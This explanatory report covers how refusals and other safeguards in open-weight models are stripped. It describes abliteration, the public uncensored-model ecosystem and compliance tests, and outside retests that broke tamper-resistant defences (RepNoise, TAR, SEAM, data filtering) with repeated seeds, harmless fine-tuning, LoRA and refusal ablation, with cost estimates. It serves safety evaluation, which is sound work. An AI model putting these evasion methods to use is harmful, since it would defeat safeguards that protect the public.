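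If a model refuses few of the tasks in a test, stripping it can't raise its score by much. As long as the stripping itself does no damage,

score as released ≤ score without refusals ≤ score as released + share of tasks refused

The upper limit assumes that the model would have solved every task it refused. A model that solves 30% of tasks and refuses 2% would score between 30% and 32% without refusals. A model that solves 30% and refuses 50% could score between 30% and 80%. Only a test of the model with its safeguards removed can narrow that range.

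K3 and GLM-5.2 are close to the first case on hacking tasks, as gpt-oss was. But K3 refuses some requests about biological weapons, so its hacking results don't show how much it could help with such weapons once its safeguards are removed.

The limits also depend on the evaluator recognizing every refusal, including evasive replies like those Meta noticed in its hacking tests.

Who hosts a model matters too. The institutes tested K3 before its weights were public, and K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their tests. Anzen Research, which audited K3 later, warns that some of its own results on refusal and knowledge partly reflect the hosting company's filters, which is a reason to distrust a hosted model's refusals. This is less of a problem for the joint assessment, because K3 attempted the tasks even when someone else hosted it.

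The comparison with US models is harder to interpret. The institutes tested those models with system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place and tested no versions with them removed. If the US models in the K3 comparison also kept their trained refusals and declined some tasks, K3's true disadvantage was larger than the difference in scores.

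In July, AISI reached a similar conclusion about other open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly ones that involved figuring out how a program works without its source code, but it complied after a few repeat attempts. AISI estimated that the two models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It says its set-up probably underestimates the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

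### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made a much more specific claim about its next model. The company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Moonshot supported this with an in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts reduced the new model's improvement over K3 by about a sixth. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model that was already available, scored higher than K3.1 Pro, at 85.7%.

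AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), however, reported that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, and that no open model had reached this level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot's and AISI's tests measure different skills, so both sets of scores can be right. But Moonshot's broader claim that the release would not push the limits of open models looks wrong for attacks on whole networks.

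K3.1 Pro's missing 9.5 points come from what the model learned, and an attacker would have to train it further to recover them. An evaluator who removed its refusals would therefore not find out what the cuts had achieved.

### Thousands of modified models

Members of the public have removed the safeguards from many smaller models and shared the modified versions. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By September 9, 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

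These figures are easy to misread. The search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that a model's refusals have been removed. Many repositories hold converted copies of models that someone else modified, and one account hosted 1,593 of these repositories. One person may also download the same model several times, for example onto a series of rented computers. For comparison, the 43.1 million downloads are only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

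The 20 most popular accounts supplied 85.8% of the downloads of stripped models, and five of them supplied 60.6%. Hugging Face could therefore make these models harder to find by acting against a few accounts, at least until other people uploaded the same files.

A later count suggests that the practice kept growing. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. This total covers only one removal method, so it doesn't indicate a decline in modified models since Sokhansanj's broader survey.

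### How often the modified models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One of the unmodified models, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, complied with 39%. Without it, the unmodified average would have been about 14%.

GPT-5 judged the replies, and partial answers counted as compliance. Sokhansanj labeled 300 replies by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with those labels on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of them. Llama 3.3 70B, another candidate judge, agreed in only 68.3%, so the choice of judge could have changed the results considerably.

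The difference between 80.0% and 19.2% is not a direct before-and-after comparison, because the exact originals of most of the modified models were not among the five. Many prompts also concerned activities regulated by European or Chinese law, such as manipulative app design and criticism of government policy. Compliance with general harmful instructions, such as requests for help with fraud, rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests to produce biased content.

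Compliance had no clear relationship with model size. A model with 14 billion parameters was the sixth most compliant of the 20, ahead of many larger ones. Several of the most compliant models came from people who had combined refusal ablation with further fine-tuning, and the top one was made by merging several models.

Sokhansanj concludes that modified models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but the study offers little evidence for this. Only 0.6% of the modified models' replies were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, but a model can reply fluently and still have lost some reasoning ability.

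### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a pilot study by the London-based nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, tried to assess how useful models' answers were as well as how often models gave them. The nonprofit put questions about terrorist activity to 27 models, most of them open, and graded almost 2,500 replies. It found that about a third of the replies gave a would-be attacker usable uplift.

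An answer counted as uplift if it offered more than a competent person could gather from web searches in a similar time. For answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the benchmark also factored in accuracy. This standard is stricter than checking whether a model complied, but it is still a judgment about the text rather than a measurement of what people achieve with it.

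The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of replies began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content, so a simple phrase search would have miscounted many of them as refusals.

Two of the 27 models were stripped versions that members of the public had made and shared. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot included their originals for comparison, but Tech Against Terrorism's release gives no separate figures for the originals, so it doesn't show how much stripping changed either model's compliance. It also omits how many of the stripped models' answers met the standard for uplift.

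The two models with their safeguards removed and two unmodified Mistral models ranked lowest for safety. Hossain and colleagues had also found weak refusals in an unmodified Mistral model. Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest along with Anthropic's closed Claude, but that ranking applies only to Falcon3 as released.

Users could often get around refusals without changing the weights. When the testers presented the same request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, still far below the rate for either of the models whose refusals had been removed.

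The pilot used each question once, in English, and covered 26 of about 150 types of misuse. Tech Against Terrorism therefore calls the results a conservative floor. Asking only once supports that description, because a real user could ask again. But the untested types of misuse could raise or lower the averages, since refusal rates varied widely by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms.

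### The Financial Times and Alice

The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, ran their own tests in 2026. The newspaper's account, republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), describes how a reporter's team removed the refusals from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with freely available software and no specialist hardware. The software's developer said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

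In a broader test of its own, Alice removed the safeguards from six models and gave each of them 110 dangerous requests (Orr, 2026, *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*). The original models consistently refused, while the modified versions answered 96–100% of the requests. Alice sells protection against AI misuse, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but its results are close to what laboratory researchers found for Llama 3.

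| | Sokhansanj | Tech Against Terrorism | Orr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped models | 20 already in circulation | 2 already in circulation | 6 that Alice stripped itself |
| Compliance of ordinary models | 19.2% on average | No separate figure | Close to zero |
| Compliance of stripped models | 80.0% on average | 89% and 100% | 96–100% |
| What graders assessed | Partial or full compliance | Compliance, and uplift over web searches | Compliance |

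The studies used different requests, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The lower average in Sokhansanj's survey probably reflects the uneven quality of the modifications as well as the different requests. Alice applied one method to models it had chosen, while Sokhansanj sampled modified models that people had uploaded.

In the Financial Times article, Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do before releasing them. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta disputed that people can remove the refusals. These tests measured compliance, so they cannot show whether the companies checked what their models can do.

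### Small models and little-known uses

People remove the safeguards from new open models soon after release and upload the modified versions to an ordinary website, where many others download them. Developers therefore have no good reason to assume that users will leave the safeguards in place, and a developer that tests an open model only with its refusals on is not testing the version that some users will run.

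What people do with stripped models is much less clear, because the models run on private computers. Michigan Public describes X users who claimed to use the models for pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model. Police and security researchers may also use them, for example to simulate attacks. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI assisted in terrorism, extremism or mass violence, but it doesn't say how many involved a stripped model.

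The circulating models are also a poor guide to the most harm an open model could do. The most common size in Sokhansanj's survey was about 8 billion parameters, and a typical repository took up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer. By contrast, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more specialized processors.

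Models modified by the public vary in quality as well as size. Almost half of the repositories in the survey offered compressed models, which store their weights at lower numerical precision and may be less accurate as a result. A poor answer from one of these may come from the original model, the removal of its refusals or the compression. To find the worst case, an evaluator has to start with the most capable open model available and remove its refusals carefully.

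Someone with the right hardware could still remove a large model's safeguards and offer it online to ordinary users. This was rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models on other companies' servers. Users of a hosted version of K3 without refusals would not have to remove the refusals themselves or pay for their own processors.

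## Tests of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Moonshot says it cut material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. To test a claim like this, an evaluator has to try to teach the model what is missing and record how much data and computing that takes. Removing the model's refusals can't test it. A few research groups have run tests that try to teach models the missing material. Some of the safeguards failed almost at once, and an attacker who already had suitable training data could undo the most durable ones with less than $100 of computing.

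### Filtering and tamper-resistant training

Filtering pre-training data means removing documents on a hazardous topic before training starts. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried this with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut the model's accuracy above random guessing by a third on a test of harmful capabilities, and preserved its useful abilities. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights, according to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

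In tamper-resistant training, a developer changes a pre-trained model's weights so that an attacker's fine-tuning will not bring back harmful behavior. Some developers use it to keep the model refusing harmful requests. Others first try to make the model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, then train it to make that knowledge hard to restore.

After an evaluator removes its safeguards, a model might answer 27% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, barely better than guessing. It may lack the knowledge, or it may still have knowledge that the test doesn't elicit. Further training on unrelated text can distinguish these possibilities, because it may restore suppressed knowledge but can't teach facts that the text doesn't contain.

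Refusal ablation is more useful against a claim that a model's refusals are permanent, because one success disproves the claim.

### Retesting RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google (2025) made the first systematic outside check of tamper-resistant training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they tested two defenses on models that the defenses' developers had published.

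The first defense, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal activations for harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other defense, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), first suppresses knowledge about biological weapons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed it withstood up to 5,000 steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning.

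Qi and colleagues mostly kept to the types of attack that each defense was supposed to withstand, and changed small details.

| Change | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same attack five times with different random choices | In some settings, the worst run was about as harmful as a model with no defense | All three attacks tested reached over 60% on WMDP's biology questions at least once, close to the undefended model |
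| Using standard training software | The attack worked better and more consistently | Attacks generally became more reliable |
| Slightly altering the training schedule | Not the focus of this test | The attack succeeded consistently |
| Changing the format of the questions and reading the whole answer | Not the focus of this test | An early version rose from about 25% to over 45% with no further training |
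| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Much of the harmful behavior returned | Much of the suppressed knowledge returned |

The developers had reported their results accurately, and Qi and colleagues could reproduce them, but the published figures were among the more favorable in a wide range of possible results. RepNoise's developers had turned off the random shuffling of training examples, so their test gave the same result every time. An attacker, however, can repeat the attack and keep the most successful version.

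The most damaging result is that harmless fine-tuning defeated both defenses, because it shows that neither had removed what it was meant to remove. RepNoise failed after training on only 100 harmless examples. TAR failed after training on biology text that the defense was designed to let the model keep. That text should not have contained the suppressed information, so the model must have retained it.

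Averaging also made TAR look stronger. Its developers' main result was the mean over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defense even in the developers' own tests. As an illustration, if 26 attacks left a model's accuracy at 25% and the two LoRA attacks raised it to 65%, the mean would be

(26 × 25 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 28%

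A reader would see a score close to guessing, while an attacker who chose LoRA would get 65%.

TAR's developers had fixed the formatting problem in a later version, but that version treated ordinary biology questions as dangerous. A defense can therefore look more durable partly because the model has become less useful.

According to Qi and colleagues, even a defense that only stopped businesses from weakening refusals by accident would help, as long as its developer claimed no more than that. They compare a good claim to a burglar-resistant safe's TL-15 rating, which means only that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They advise developers to name the attacks a defense covers, design tests specifically to break it, repeat those tests with different random seeds and emphasize the worst result.

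### Attacks without fine-tuning

In later tests in TamperBench, each of the five specially defended versions of Llama 3 failed against at least one attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, showed that an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model.

They used TAR and a newer defense called SEAM to protect the refusals of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. SEAM arranges the weights so that training a model toward harmful answers also ruins its general abilities. Refusal ablation involves no such training, so it does not trigger this damage. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled, as judged by another model.

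| Test set | No added defense, ablated | SEAM, before | SEAM, ablated | TAR, before | TAR, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85 | 2 | 73 | 5 | 26 |
| AdvBench | 97 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 62 |
| HarmBench | 97 | 1 | 93 | 29 | 33 |

These figures favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 different edits to each model and counted a request as fulfilled if any edited version complied. But ten edits chosen in advance did almost as well against SEAM, with rates of 70%, 96% and 93%. TAR resisted these ten edits better, though it is unclear by how much, because the paper elsewhere gives a rate of 77% for TAR on HarmBench after the full search.

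Kuo and colleagues also propose a defense against ablation. It lowered the attacks' success rates by 10–20%. They warn that any safeguard that strengthens a model's refusals without removing the underlying knowledge remains vulnerable to simple attacks. Leaving the knowledge out of the training data avoids that particular problem.

### How much training Deep Ignorance withstood

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with ordinary data and some with filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which came to 8–9% of documents. A milder version used a second model to review the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored about half of them. Filtering added less than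 1% to the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. A model that knows little biology can exploit such patterns to score far above the 25% expected from blind guessing, so correcting WMDP scores only for guessing may not be enough. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

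On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the filtered topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best defenses added after pre-training. They also passed the test that RepNoise and TAR had failed, since fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text restored no hazardous knowledge. The same Wikipedia training quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a leading defense that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

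O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to continue for thousands more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one of these attacks at about $50. It treats 10,000 steps as roughly what an attacker would need to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present that number as what the filtered models withstood, but computing is a minor obstacle on either reading.

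Data may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble than WMDP's relatively harmless substitute. But if other attackers can get a copy of the dataset or the retrained model, only the first has to pay.

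Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. When they supplied the abstract with each question, the filtered models did well. Circuit Breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. They point out that a person who can search for the information could also read it without the model's help. That limits the danger more when the source states the answer plainly than when the model has to apply the information to a practical problem.

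### Filtering viral proteins

Protein language models work on strings of letters that stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They learn by filling in hidden letters, and biologists use the trained models to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually publish the weights. Similar models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, so some developers leave viral data out of training.

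Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and other institutions, tested how long the effect of such filtering lasts. They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one version on all the data and others on filtered data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries.

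They measured capability in three ways. The table shows how leaving out viral proteins affected the largest model.

| Measure | What the model has to do | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Fill in hidden amino acids | Clearly worse | Almost unchanged |
| Mutation effects | Rank mutations by their effect in laboratory experiments | Average correlation fell by 0.124 | Almost unchanged |
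| Contact prediction | Identify distant parts of a protein that touch when it folds | Precision fell by 2.8 percentage points | Precision rose by 0.6 points |

Filtering had a greater effect in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

The losses were uneven, however. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for 6 of the 31 viral mutation datasets but more than half of the total loss in correlation. The average correlation on those six fell by 0.342, while the correlation for the influenza family hardly changed. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so its correlation there had further to fall. An average over all viruses can therefore hide that a filter had almost no effect on a particular virus.

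Maiwald and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Language modelling in the 3-billion-parameter model took the most computation to recover, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations). That is 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, or $47–79 at $4 an hour. Mutation prediction took less, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs.

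By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter per token. The original training run used about 315 billion tokens, so it needed roughly

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5,700 exaFLOPs

Even the highest estimate for recovery is about 0.4% of that. Recovery improved performance on viral proteins much more than it reduced performance on other proteins, which fell only slightly.

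Larger models needed more compute to recover their language modelling. The 650-million-parameter model needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, and the smallest models needed less than 0.04. Larger models learned faster from each step, but they had more to recover. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could become a real obstacle for much larger models, though they trained each model only once and tested a single model family.

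UK AISI calls filtering effective and selective in these models, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". This conclusion seems right for the abilities tested, but none of the three measures shows how much harm a model could help someone do.

### Why the unfiltered version matters

Outsiders often have access only to the filtered model, so they can't compare it with an unfiltered version. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Its developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have nuclei) from its training data. Fine-tuning the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans improved some of its abilities with such viruses. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the result can't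 show whether fine-tuning restored all of the lost ability or only some of it.

According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, filtering in such models slows down or deters adversaries but doesn't block them outright. To measure the delay, an evaluator needs a target score, such as the score of the same model trained without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones, so others can repeat the comparison. Moonshot's score for the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would be a usable target, but it comes from Moonshot's own test.

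### Durability as an attack budget

A claim that a safeguard is "durable" or "tamper-resistant" is hard to test unless it includes a budget. A testable version would say that, for every attack of certain named types that uses at most a stated amount of data and computing,

score after the attack ≤ stated limit

The developer also has to specify which test produces the score, how many attempts an attacker may make, and whether the attacker may give the model documents or a search tool.

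The protein study shows how an outsider would check such a claim. Suppose the developer of the 3-billion-parameter model had claimed that an attacker with the missing protein data and a certain sum for computing could not make the model perform as well as the unfiltered version. The outsider would fine-tune the model, test it at intervals and compare the cost of matching the unfiltered version with that sum. At the researchers' assumed efficiency, $4 pays for an hour on one processor, or about 1.2 exaFLOPs of useful work.

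| Claimed budget | Computing it buys | Claim about language modelling | Claim about mutation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 6 exaFLOPs | Survives | Undecided |
| $40 | 12 exaFLOPs | Survives | Refuted |
| $60 | 18 exaFLOPs | Undecided | Refuted |
| $100 | 30 exaFLOPs | Refuted | Refuted |

Some claims remain undecided because the model regained the removed ability at an unknown point between two tests. More frequent testing would settle them. Whether a claim is true also depends on which task is measured. The claim that a safeguard withstands $40 of fine-tuning holds if the developer promises only that the model will be bad at filling in viral sequences, but it is false for predicting mutations.

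A safeguard that "survives" has been shown to withstand only this attack. Maiwald and colleagues tried only full fine-tuning on the missing data, and they think cheaper methods may exist, so their $79 is an upper limit on what an attacker would need to spend on computing. The outsider should also repeat the attack with different random seeds, given what happened to RepNoise and TAR. Full recovery is a demanding standard, because an attacker may need only part of the lost ability.

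Deep Ignorance claims resistance to fine-tuning up to a stated number of steps and tokens, but public descriptions of it can easily omit that limit. In the University of Oxford's press release (2025), Casper says that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". No experiment could establish that, and the paper itself says its attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. UK AISI has described filtering as over ten times more effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. This is a fair comparison of methods, but if very little training defeats the other defences, ten times that amount can still be small.

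Whether a budget is large enough depends on the attacker. A safeguard that costs $80 to undo would hardly delay the well-funded adversary that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, so nearly all its protection would have to come from how hard the data is to get.

Most of the relevant data on viral proteins is already public. Maiwald and colleagues still see some promise in restricting access to new data, because their models needed examples from a virus family to perform well on it and learned little about it from other families. Text about weapons may be much harder to collect, but neither Deep Ignorance nor the protein study measured how hard it would be for an attacker to collect it.
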